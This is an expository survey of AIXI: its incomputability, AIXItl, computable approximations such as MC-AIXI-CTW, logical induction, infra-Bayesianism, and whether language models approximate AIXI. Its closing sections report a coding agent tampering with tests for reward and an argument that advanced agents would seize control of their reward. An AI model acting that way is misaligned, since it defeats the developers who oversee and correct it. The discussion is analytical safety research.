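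Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring hypotheses that are accessible rather than those that are simple in some absolute sense. Someone who has never heard of *Hamlet* needs the full text to reproduce it, while someone with a copy on the shelf needs only the title. They define a learner's information vantage point, $q$, as everything it can already look up. The machine $U$ can consult $q$ while it runs a program, so a short program can fetch a long text, a data set or an interpreter for another language. (They call $q$ an oracle, but it is stored data, unrelated to reflective oracles.) The new prior $M^q(x)$ is the probability that $U$, with access to $q$, prints data beginning with $x$ when it runs a random program.

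Let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with code $p$, and let $L$ be the total loss in bits. The main theorem states that for any data $x$, even data that an adversary has chosen,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c.$$

The constant $c$ depends only on $U$. The logarithm measures how many bits $M^q$ would save on this data if it also had access to $p$. A rival can therefore beat $M^q$ by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that is missing from $q$. The proof shows that, up to constants, a universal predictor with access to $p$ does at least as well as $\mu_p$ and does no worse when it also has access to $q$.

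For example, a program that contains next year's results for 100 evenly matched games could beat $M^q$ by 100 bits, but nobody can write that program this year. A good weather model might have ten million bits of code, and if $q$ is empty, the theorem might allow $M^q$ to lose to the model by that much. If the model is in $q$ and a 40-bit command retrieves it, $M^q$ loses by at most about 40 bits.

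This is a convincing answer to the objection that a predictor's language is arbitrary. $q$ can include any better language that is available, and no realistic competitor has one that isn't. Two learners with different information will have different priors, but that seems right. The predictor remains incomputable, though Ebtekar and colleagues think leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

The theorem implies much less about action. It assumes that the same data arrive whatever the predictor does. Ebtekar and colleagues mention AIXI only briefly, as a model that could help people anticipate how future agents will behave. The agent that does nothing for a reward of 0.1 a step predicts its own history perfectly, yet it may be missing nine tenths of the available reward.

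The theorem also can't carry over to reward in general. In HeavenHell, "start with the left action" and "start with the right action" are both accessible policies from any vantage point, since each takes only a few bits to describe. One gets a reward of 1 at every step and the other gets 0. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't stay within a constant of both, because one wrong choice puts it one point further behind at every step.

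A $q$ that contains a lot of information can still help an agent indirectly. If it includes many reports of people who deviated and prospered, a world in which this agent would also prosper may have a shorter description than one that punishes this agent alone. In the worked example, adding two bits to the harsh world's description would be enough to make the agent deviate. But information in $q$ could also shorten that description, and the theorem does not determine which will happen.

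## What is lost when AIXI is cut down to something computable?

Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017) that no program can compute AIXI's choices, whichever universal machine defines the prior. If a program could, a second program could use it to run an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own course, so the reward it expects from continuing would shrink towards 0. But this environment would be one of its hypotheses and would fit everything it had seen. If the environment's weight were $2^{-100}$, deviating would be worth at least $2^{-100}$ of the best conceivable reward, and AIXI would deviate as soon as it expected less than that from continuing. This is a contradiction, because AIXI cannot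 deviate from what AIXI would do.

### How far AIXI is from computable

A question is limit-computable if a program can eventually settle on the right answer, even if there is no general way to tell when it has. For questions one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, a program needs a halting oracle to do even this. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at worst limit-computable, because ordinary computers cannot converge on the answers to harder questions.

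| Agent | Exactly optimal choices | Choices within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AI$\mu$, which knows a computable world | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI | One level higher | Limit-computable |
| Knowledge-seeking agents with a finite horizon | One level higher | Limit-computable |
| BayesExp | One level higher | Limit-computable |
| Reflective AIXI | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |

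The entries are upper limits on the difficulty. They show that a small margin for error makes most of these agents one level easier, because actions can tie, and finding out that two values are equal is harder than finding out which is larger. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of what two actions are worth. If the true values are 0.7 and 0.6, the estimates eventually separate and the program settles on the better action. If both values are exactly 0.7, the order of the estimates may keep switching forever, and a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate then never settles.

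A program that tolerates small losses can avoid this. It keeps its current choice until the estimate for the other action is higher by more than, say, 0.01. Once both estimates are close enough to their limits, it stops switching and settles on an action whose value is within 0.01 of the best. The margin can shrink towards 0 over time without making the agent harder to compute.

Leike and Hutter state that exact AIXI is not limit-computable. But their theorem about the difficulty of ties concerns an agent that maximises reward in one specially built environment, and they prove weaker lower bounds for AIXI itself.

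The way the definition counts rewards can also raise AIXI's level of incomputability. Hutter's 2005 definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. Under this definition, the agent takes the 0.01. With some universal machines, even its near-optimal choices are not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter therefore prefer to count every reward the agent receives, which leads it to the sensible choice of 1 in this example and is easier to approximate.

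### AIXItl

Limit-computability is of little practical use if nobody knows when to stop the program. Hutter's AIXItl has fixed limits and always finishes. It searches for good policies among short, fast programs rather than estimating the universal prior directly. Each program must output an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the reward it will receive from then on.

A useless program could claim an enormous reward, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that their ratings never exceed their true expected reward under AIXI's mixture $\xi$. It works as follows:

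1. Before its first action, it goes through all strings of a certain length, $l_P$ bits, and checks which of them prove, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overrates itself. It keeps those programs.
2. It discards every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. It runs each remaining program on the history for at most $t$ computation steps. A program that hasn't answered by then gets a rating of 0.
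4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.
5. It receives a percept, adds it to the history and goes back to step 3.

If one program proposes going left with a rating of 40, another proposes going right with a rating of 55, and a third runs out of time, AIXItl goes right. At the next step it may follow the first program instead.

Each action takes up to about $t \cdot 2^l$ computation steps. With $l$ = 200, programs can be at most 25 characters long, barely enough to print an endless row of zeros in an ordinary programming language. There are about $10^{60}$ such programs, and a machine that checked $10^{18}$ per second would need more than $10^{24}$ times the age of the universe to choose one action. The search for proofs is even larger, because a one-page proof of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits, and there are more than $10^{7000}$ strings of that length.

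Hutter's optimality theorem compares AIXItl with every program that respects the limits $l$ and $t$ and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that it never overrates itself. After any history, AIXItl's self-rating is at least as high as that of any such program. The theorem compares justified claims, and Hutter acknowledged that it leaves out some good programs. A program may choose well but be unable to estimate its reward in time, or it may never overrate itself but have no short proof of this.

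Another problem is that AIXItl switches between programs, and a program it follows for one move may depend on making the next ten moves itself. Similarly, a chess player who takes over someone else's game may not know how to continue the attack. Hutter expected switching to matter less when life divides into separate episodes, like games of chess. The ratings are also expectations under $\xi$, so a highly rated program can still get little reward in the real world if the prior is bad.

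### Why no computable predictor is universal

AIXItl is only one way to make AIXI computable, and a better one might have far smaller drawbacks. But every computable version has to give up part of what makes AIXI attractive, even for prediction alone. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the reason to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Putnam wanted a universal predictor to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself.

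No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence it fails on by computing its probabilities for the next bit at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives at most 1/2. If it gives a 1 a probability of 0.7, we write 0. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin flip. After 100 bits, it has given the true sequence a probability of at most $2^{-100}$.

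Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's prior escapes Putnam's argument for the probabilities of whole strings but not for predictions. The string probabilities are lower semicomputable, and the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a universal member. The predictions are only limit-computable, and a version of Putnam's argument applies to limit-computable predictors too. Approximating the predictions doesn't help, because anyone who uses an approximation has to decide when to stop improving it. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which can't be universal. If no program can make it, the universal predictor isn't attainable even by approximation.

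Shane Legg quantified this limit in 2006. In his sense, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The program that builds Putnam's sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so a predictor of 1,000 bits fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits to describe. A predictor that learns every sequence of up to $n$ bits of complexity must therefore have a complexity of about $n$ bits. Such predictors exist, but Legg also proved that, for any given formal system and large enough $n$, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor is one of them.

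Legg's result applies to AIXItl too, because the numbers $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ are part of its description. The rest of its instructions fit on a page, however large those limits are. But if AIXItl is to learn every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity, the three numbers must together contain about a million bits of information. A very large round number is not enough, because a short formula can describe it. The time limit would have to be so large that no short program could specify it.

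### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff's prior can't combine their usual replies to two objections. They answer the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary programming language by saying that all versions of it converge as data come in. They also say that programs can approximate the prior, in response to the objection that nobody can compute it. Neth argues that these replies conflict because the approximations need not converge.

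Suppose two engineers approximate the prior in different ways and end up with predictors $A$ and $B$. Putnam's method produces a sequence to which $A$ gives probability 0, but $B$ can give the same sequence a probability of, say, 1/8. If the data follow that sequence, $B$'s probability for the correct next bit approaches 1, while $A$'s never exceeds 1/2. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, $B$ must also give positive probability to the two predictors moving towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence. The choice between approximations can therefore keep affecting predictions however much data arrives.

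One possible reply is to accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but they would all assume that certain computable patterns never occur, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Another reply is that a reasoner can hold the exact prior and use approximations only to work out what it implies, as someone might use 3.14 for π. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute, since everything it does depends on what it has computed. This objection seems strong against an AI system, whose behaviour is just the output of its program.

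The best answer seems to be to claim less. The bound on a mixture's loss holds for any collection of predictors, including a finite one with time limits. If a program gives equal weight to 1,024 forecasting methods and allows each of them one second per prediction, its total loss never exceeds that of the best method by more than 10 bits, whatever the data. This holds even for Putnam's sequence, because the method that predicts it has to run the entire mixture first and so takes more than one second. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every computable predictor can fall infinitely far behind another predictor that takes about as long to run. Adding that other predictor to the mixture increases its running time, and the new mixture can fall behind yet another predictor in the same way. They recommend aiming for the ideal bound when the predictor has far more computing power than its competitors.

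A computable approximation of AIXI therefore keeps only its advantage over methods that use less computation. Whether this is enough depends on what produces the data. The weather is unlikely to change in response to a forecast, but an opponent in matching pennies with a slightly faster computer has every reason to simulate the approximation and play against its predictions.

Approximation also weakens the case for favouring simplicity. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's predictor succeeds because it gives every hypothesis in its class some weight, and that its preference for short programs adds no provable benefit beyond this. The same predictors can be written as mixtures with other weights, or as the output of universal machines fed biased coin flips. A computable approximation keeps the preference for short programs but gives some computable sequences no weight at all. If short programs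 still help it to predict well, that must be because of the kind of data it meets, and the convergence theorem doesn't explain why they would help.

### Which repairs survive?

Repairs that enlarge AIXI's hypothesis class lose the most. Programs can approach a reflective oracle in the limit, but after any finite time their provisional answers may contradict one another, so an agent that uses them is not guaranteed a grain of truth. The proofs that self-predicting agents such as AIQI act well in rich classes of environments rely on that guarantee.

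Repairs that change how the agent uses its record or its plans transfer better to computable agents. A program of any size can predict its own next move from its past moves, take random actions at a fixed rate or let a mentor take over. Hardened AIXI's method also transfers, though it has trouble with searches that improve over time. The theorems about these methods no longer apply when the predictor is computable, but a designer can still use the methods and test the result.

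BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI. Leike and Hutter replace BayesExp's exact choices with near-optimal ones and prove that the resulting agent is limit-computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal, provided that its effective horizon grows slowly enough. Turning this agent into a program that always finishes computing its next action would require a smaller class of environments.

### An agent that never has to think

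AIXI's definition also leaves out a decision that every real agent has to make, which is how long to think. Suppose an agent can answer a sum at once with a 60% chance of being right, or work it out on paper with a 95% chance. A right answer earns 1, and the time spent on paper reduces the reward by 0.25. Answering at once is worth 0.60 and working it out is worth 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so the agent should work it out. AIXI would already know the answer, so using paper would only reduce its reward by 0.25. Its formula includes no penalty for calculation and no possibility that a $\max$ might return the wrong action.

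For the same reason, AIXI never needs a faster processor or a better version of itself. A crude approximation can also assign no value to such upgrades, even though they would help it. For example, a chess program that plans as if it will make the best move at every later turn will calculate no gain from buying hardware that would improve those moves. Some defenders reply that an optimal intelligence has no use for self-improvement, which only turns a weak approximation into a stronger one. That is true of AIXI as defined, but the definition doesn't explain how a weak system might improve itself.

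Wyeth accepted the general point in July 2025, writing that he no longer believed the theory of AIXI could directly address bounded rationality, the problem of acting well with limited computation. He still thought studying approximations might help. He also said critics were asking for a lot, since a complete theory would amount to the best program for a given physical machine, and even a rough solution would practically solve AI.

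Wyeth instead asked how an embedded agent should act if it had unlimited computing power. He was not sure that this question has a definite answer, because any agent inside a computationally limited universe is limited too. We can imagine computing power growing forever, but the result may depend on whose power grows faster. In matching pennies, for example, a player whose computing power grows faster than the opponent's can eventually predict the opponent's moves.

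### Logical induction

Two rival research programmes start from the limits that AIXI ignores. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, deals with uncertainty about unfinished calculations. For example, before computing the billionth digit of π, a reasoner might want to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of π, so each possibility must already have probability 0 or 1.

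A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if false. Traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell, and each must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. The prices must keep every such trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market kept charging 0.2 for shares in "this digit of π is a 7", for digits too remote to calculate in time. If a tenth of those digits are sevens, a trader could sell one share in each and gain an average of 0.1 per share forever. The price therefore has to fall to 0.1, as long as no quick method can pick out the sevens.

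Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can set such prices. The prices converge to limits that obey the laws of probability. The program also learns to trust theorems of a recognisable kind before there has been time to prove them. In the limit, its beliefs about an unknown sequence of bits dominate Solomonoff's prior. Unlike AIXI, it produces definite probabilities every day without an infinite calculation.

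The known program is far too slow to use, and the theorems give no useful bound on how many days it needs to learn something. The theory also covers only belief, so updateless decision theory still has to specify how to choose actions. Defenders of AIXI grant that Solomonoff induction leaves out uncertainty about calculations, but answer that future systems may handle their limits in ways nobody can yet foresee, and that the ideal without limits may remain a useful reference point whichever method succeeds. This is a reasonable defence of studying AIXI, but in making it they concede that AIXI doesn't describe how such systems will reason.

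### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose hypothesis class doesn't contain the real world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe one regularity and leave everything else open. In the earlier puzzle, where every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before it, an infra-Bayesian agent can adopt a hypothesis that specifies this repetition and leaves the other bits unconstrained.

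Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while a process too complex for the agent to model controls the right one. The agent has learned only that the right lever gives at least 0.6 on average. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a full description of how the right lever behaves, and every description it can consider may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent values the right lever at 0.6 and pulls it, even if the process behind it is another agent with more computing power.

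The main guarantees all apply when one of the agent's partial hypotheses is true and the class of hypotheses can be learned without irreversible mistakes. In the long run, the agent then gets at least as much reward as the true hypothesis allows it to secure. In 2024, Kosoy proved a bound on how much an agent loses while learning in a simpler setting, where it repeatedly chooses among options whose outcomes its hypotheses only partly specify.

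Pessimism can make the agent pass up a better option. If a third lever always gave a reward of 0.7, the agent would choose it over the right lever, even if the right lever in fact gave 0.95. The guarantee also depends on having a true partial hypothesis that is informative enough to be useful, and it doesn't remove the problem of traps. The general theory also doesn't provide an efficient program for rich classes of hypotheses.

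Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism increasingly promising and describes it as an attempt to invent algorithms with provably good properties. His reservation is that a superintelligent system could have taken such inventions further than its human designers did, and their theory would then describe it poorly. AIXI's defenders have also begun to use sets of distributions, as Wyeth and Hutter do when they interpret a semimeasure's missing probability as ignorance. But these sets cover only the probability that programs fail to assign, so a world that no program can describe remains outside the agent's hypotheses.

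## Can approximations of AIXI compete with agents built from heuristics?

AIXItl could take longer than the age of the universe to choose one action. Researchers who want a version of AIXI they can run have therefore kept the outline of its formula and replaced the parts that need too much computation with faster methods. Designers of heuristic agents instead choose methods because they work in practice, without deriving them from a definition of optimal behaviour. The approximations of AIXI do well on small games, but nobody has shown that they can match the best heuristic agents, which now run on large language models. Some of AIXI's defenders think that language models are themselves approximations of AIXI.

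### Context trees instead of programs

AIXI's formula requires a mixture over all programs and a search through all possible futures. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced both. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts percepts with context tree weighting (CTW), a data-compression method from 1995, and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all.

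CTW treats the history as a string of bits and predicts each bit from the ones just before it, which form its context. A context tree determines how far back to look. For example, it might look back one bit if the last bit was 0 and three bits if it was 1. For each context, the tree counts how often a 0 or a 1 came next. If a context has been followed by three 1s and one 0, the tree gives another 1 a probability of (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7.

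Nobody knows in advance which tree suits the world, so CTW averages over every tree up to a maximum depth. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and MC-AIXI-CTW used depths of 32 to 96 bits, so it can't consider them one at a time. It uses a shortcut instead. For each context $s$ below the maximum depth, it calculates

$$P(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{count}}(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(0s)\,P(1s).$$

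$P_{\text{count}}(s)$ is the probability of all the bits that have followed $s$ so far, computed from the counts for $s$ alone. The other term splits $s$ into two longer contexts, each of which includes one earlier bit. Each choice between stopping and splitting halves a tree's prior weight, so large trees start with less weight than small ones, much as long programs do in AIXI. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the latest history, so a tree with a maximum depth of 96 needs 97 updates per bit, however long the agent has been running.

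To choose an action, the agent simulates hundreds or thousands of futures. At each step of a simulation, it picks an action, draws a percept from its mixture, and updates the mixture as if the percept were real. Each simulation runs for 2 to 12 steps, and then the agent reverses the updates. The search most often picks actions that led to high rewards in earlier simulations, but gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried.

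An agent that looks only a few steps ahead would miss many of the opportunities to explore that AIXI would take, so Veness and colleagues made their agent act at random part of the time during learning, a heuristic that does not appear in AIXI's definition. In tic-tac-toe, nearly all of the agent's early moves were random, and about 60% were still random after half a million moves. They then turned off the random moves and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 steps.

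| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

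The games use different reward scales, but all these results are close to the best possible. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the highest possible average reward in the agent's position against the opponent it faced is 1/18, or about 0.056.

In the tiger game, the agent has to work out when to listen and when to open one of two doors. Opening the door with the tiger gives a reward of −100, and opening the door with the gold gives 10. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If two reports agree, the agent can be 97% sure, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. In the extended version, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only while standing, so it has to plan a sequence of actions. A simpler planner that used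 the same predictions but built no search tree averaged −0.97 in this version, compared with 3.97 for the full agent.

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two existing agents on every game those agents could play. One, Active-LZ, predicts with a different compression algorithm and learned much more slowly. The other, U-Tree, dates from 1996 and is closer to a heuristic agent. It splits a state in two when a statistical test suggests the new states lead to different rewards, and its results depend on settings that someone has to tune. It has no performance guarantee, but it did well on most games.

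The hardest test was a version of Pacman in a 17-by-17 maze with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent didn't know the layout and could sense only the walls around it, nearby food, and ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score improved with more experience and more search, which made Veness and colleagues optimistic that the agent would scale.

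Their theory covers far fewer worlds than AIXI's. It assumes that each percept depends on a fixed number of recent steps, that the rules never change, and that the agent can recover from every mistake. They argue that in such worlds an agent that lives long enough can bring its average reward arbitrarily close to the best possible, though they concede that the argument is not completely rigorous.

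### Who chooses the features?

Some patterns, such as "infections have risen for ten days", are easy to describe but hard to express as a tree of recent bits. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) instead let the tree's branches depend on yes-or-no questions about the whole history.

They tested the agent on a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people with 5,451 connections. At each step, it could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine up to all of it. The reward fell at each step by 1 for each person quarantined and 0.5 for each person vaccinated. Positive tests also reduced the reward, and ending the epidemic added 2 per person. When vaccines were weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost constantly. When they were strong, it mostly vaccinated and added quarantines at well-chosen moments. Neither U-Tree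 nor PARSS-DT, another method that splits states, improved with training.

The agent's success depended heavily on which questions it received. The researchers generated 1,489 questions, about topics such as the infection rate in different parts of the network, and used a selection procedure to cut them down to a small set. When they used a standard selection method instead of their own, the agent got worse as it trained. Even with the better method, it never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice was useless, because no question in the set could reveal this. Yang-Zhao and colleagues say its behaviour was clearly not optimal, except possibly in one experiment.

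AIXI would not need anyone to supply questions, because its hypothesis class already contains every pattern that a program can compute. An approximation has a limited class, and if the class leaves out something important, more data won't correct this. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) therefore lets a person add new models while the agent is running. A new model has no record of past predictions, so the agent gives it the same total loss as the whole mixture has so far. If the new model then gives each actual reward twice the probability that the model with the most weight does, its weight relative to that model's rises about a thousandfold in ten steps.

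In the experiments, a program stood in for the human expert. Every 4,000 steps, it replaced the weakest model with a new one. At first only 5% of a new model's questions were useful, and this share rose by five percentage points with each replacement. Over five runs, the agent did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT at controlling the epidemic and at a taxi game shrunk from a 5-by-5 grid to 2 by 5. At rock-paper-scissors it was less stable than U-Tree, though it eventually played optimally. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method shifts much of the burden of learning to the human expert.

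This is a reasonable way for people and programs to work together, but it weakens the contrast with heuristic agents. The agent weighs its models by Bayes's rule, as AIXI does, but people supplied the knowledge of what matters in an epidemic by choosing questions they expected to help.

### An approximation without search

Search takes up most of MC-AIXI-CTW's time. AIQI doesn't need search because it predicts the return of each action directly. Kim and Lee built a computable version called AIQI-CTW and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. Given the same computing time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward in all three.

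The test gave MC-AIXI-CTW much less computation than it needs for near-optimal play. The agent ran 200 simulations per move in rock-paper-scissors, where Veness and colleagues had needed 5,000, and 40 on the grid, where they had needed 500. The test also ended learning after 5,000 steps, while near-optimal poker had taken five million. Kim and Lee say they made these cuts to keep the running time manageable, and that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their result therefore concerns performance when computing time is short, and suggests that an agent may then do better to learn from many quick actions than to plan a few at length.

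AIQI's optimality theorem does not explain this success, because AIQI-CTW doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its context trees have limited depth, so they can't guarantee a grain of truth, and the program omits the gap between recorded returns that the proof uses.

Neither program faced a leading heuristic agent. The earlier papers tested their agents mainly against methods that split states, and none included a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the approach behind most strong game-playing programs. These experiments show that a program can use parts of AIXI's design and learn several different games without being redesigned for each. They give no reason to expect such a program to beat the strongest competitors, and at present someone would first have to supply it with suitable features.

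### Training networks on the output of random programs

A neural network can learn its own features, so another approach is to train one to imitate AIXI's predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can sample from Solomonoff's prior by running random programs, although nobody can compute it. They trained networks in three steps:

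1. Generate a random program.
2. Run it for a limited time and record what it prints.
3. Adjust the network so that it gives a higher probability to each symbol of the output, based on the symbols before it.

They then repeated this with many other programs. Suppose 1,000 of the recorded outputs begin with 0101, and 900 of those continue with a 0. The network's average loss is lowest if it gives that 0 a probability of 0.9, which is roughly what the prior would give it. The network therefore learns to predict roughly as if it had weighed all the programs, without having to find or weigh any of them.

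The limits on program length, running time and output length make the samples differ slightly from Solomonoff's prior, but the difference disappears as the limits rise. Most random programs print nothing of interest. By choosing programs from a biased distribution, Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the share of interesting ones 137-fold. They proved that if every program can still occur and a few mild conditions hold, the resulting prior is still universal, because it matches the prior of some other universal machine. The experimenters' idea of an interesting program thus shapes the prior, as an arbitrary choice of machine does in AIXI.

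In theory, the network converges to the ideal predictor if it has unlimited data, can represent that predictor, and finds it during training. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic, so they also ran experiments. They trained several sizes of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), LSTMs (an older type that reads one symbol at a time) and other designs. Within each design, larger networks predicted better.

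The clearest result came from data generated by random context trees, for which CTW makes the best possible predictions. After training, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM predicted 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols as well as CTW did, the method that MC-AIXI-CTW's designers had programmed by hand.

No exact benchmark exists for data from a universal machine, because nobody can compute the ideal predictions. Large transformers trained on such data transferred what they had learned to other tasks. This is encouraging, but it could mean either that they were approaching Solomonoff's predictor or that they had learned a collection of patterns that short programs tend to print.

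Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain a network's success on new sequences. Many functions fit the same data, as in their example of the unknown function, so a network that predicts new sequences well must have favoured some of those functions before training.

### Do networks prefer short programs?

If neural networks favour functions that short programs can compute, they resemble Solomonoff's predictor in an important respect. Their success depends on which function they learn when many would fit the data. Textbooks often attribute it to a large network's ability to approximate any function, but that isn't enough, because a histogram can do the same, as Ebtekar and colleagues note.

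One piece of evidence is a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that drawing random weights until a wide network fits the data will probably produce a function that a much narrower network could compute. This happens because a wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one in a disproportionately large number of ways. Narrow networks correspond to small circuits, which are similar to short programs but not the same. A circuit has no loops, for example, so a pattern that a program generates by repeating one instruction a million times may need an enormous circuit. Arthur Jacot found another possible link in 2026. Under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a network's weights closely tracks the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, but it isn't clear that ordinary training makes this measure small.

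Transformers come closer to general-purpose computers when they write out intermediate steps, because they can use the text as memory. Researchers have also found that language models learn from examples in a prompt in a way that resembles Bayesian inference, and some compare it to Solomonoff induction.

Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They say researchers still need to establish whether the known preference for narrow networks extends to short programs in general, and what it implies for the training methods people use in practice. The evidence makes it plausible that networks share some of the preference for simplicity in Solomonoff's predictor, but it doesn't measure how closely they approximate that predictor.

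Language models train on human text instead of the output of random programs, but with the same objective. A model that gives the next symbol a probability of 1/8 can encode it in 3 bits, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that training on internet text approximates universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. Training on text also gives the model a lot of background knowledge, and so a richer information vantage point in Ebtekar and colleagues' sense.

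### Are language models approximations of AIXI?

Agents that run on language models can now do work far beyond anything the direct approximations have attempted. The 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Whether approximations of AIXI are already the strongest agents or are far behind heuristic ones depends on which kind these agents are.

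AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that started in 2026, takes the first view. Its founders call language models the best approximation of AIXI they know of. They also expect agents that keep learning from reward over long periods to converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They study AIXI to predict the dangers of such agents and test possible safeguards, and they say they would oppose training language models to be more like it. They admit that the claim about convergence needs a more rigorous basis, and that they don't know what path the agents would follow or how close to AIXI they would get.

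Self-AIXI and AIQI offer some theoretical support for this, since they suggest that a predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work, and a language model is a very powerful predictor. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI's design would then call for adding explicit planning to the predictor. They consider it an open question how far current agents do this, whether through programs that direct the model's search or through further training on reward. They also list continual learning, very long texts and robust planning as clear weaknesses of present models. These are central to what AIXI does, so present models resemble AIXI much more closely in how they predict than in how they act.

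One objection to treating language models as approximations of AIXI is that they came from engineering, not from the theory. Genewein and colleagues grant that the theory of AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They add that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem even with more computing power, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of value. The founders of AIXI Labs agree that working systems usually come before the theory that explains them. But a system can approximate AIXI even if its builders didn't use the theory, just as steam engines obeyed the laws of thermodynamics long before anyone had written those laws down.

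A more serious objection is that AIXI treats reward as the goal itself, while developers of practical systems use it to signal what they want. Developers who reward a coding agent when its tests pass want working code, and if the agent learns to tamper with the tests, they change the training. A critic of AIXI Labs argues that AIXI therefore solves a different problem from the one that advanced AI has to solve. On this view, developers use short episodes because they are easier to judge, and train on human text first to make it easier to predict how a model will apply what it learns. The critic considers the real problem closer to an assistance game, in which an agent helps someone whose wishes it has to infer.

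Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward. The critic does not dispute this for the agents they describe. Those agents were built to solve a problem in which reward never had to communicate anything, so it is no surprise that they ignore what it is meant to communicate. But the critic sees little reason to expect useful systems to develop the same way when their developers keep selecting for ones that respond to what the reward is meant to communicate.

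The founders of AIXI Labs give a partial answer. They say the central difficulty is teaching an agent to act for people without letting it corrupt the teaching. They also say textbook reinforcement learning misses this difficulty because it assumes every mistake is reversible. AIXI's worlds can contain irreversible mistakes. Wyeth, of AIXI Labs, claims only that AIXI is the simplest model in which the problems of aligning a superintelligence appear. That could be true even if no real system converges to AIXI, so it conflicts with little of what the critic says.

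### What would settle it

Both views predict that language models will keep solving harder problems, so more such successes won't show which is right. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair test would compare it with a network design together with its training method. A finished model should be compared only with an AIXI that has learned from the same data. A specialised method may beat AIXI on a narrow set of tasks, but AIXI must eventually win as the set widens to include all computable tasks. If modern systems approximate AIXI, their advantage over specialised methods should therefore grow as the tasks become more varied and more of them have to be learned from scratch.

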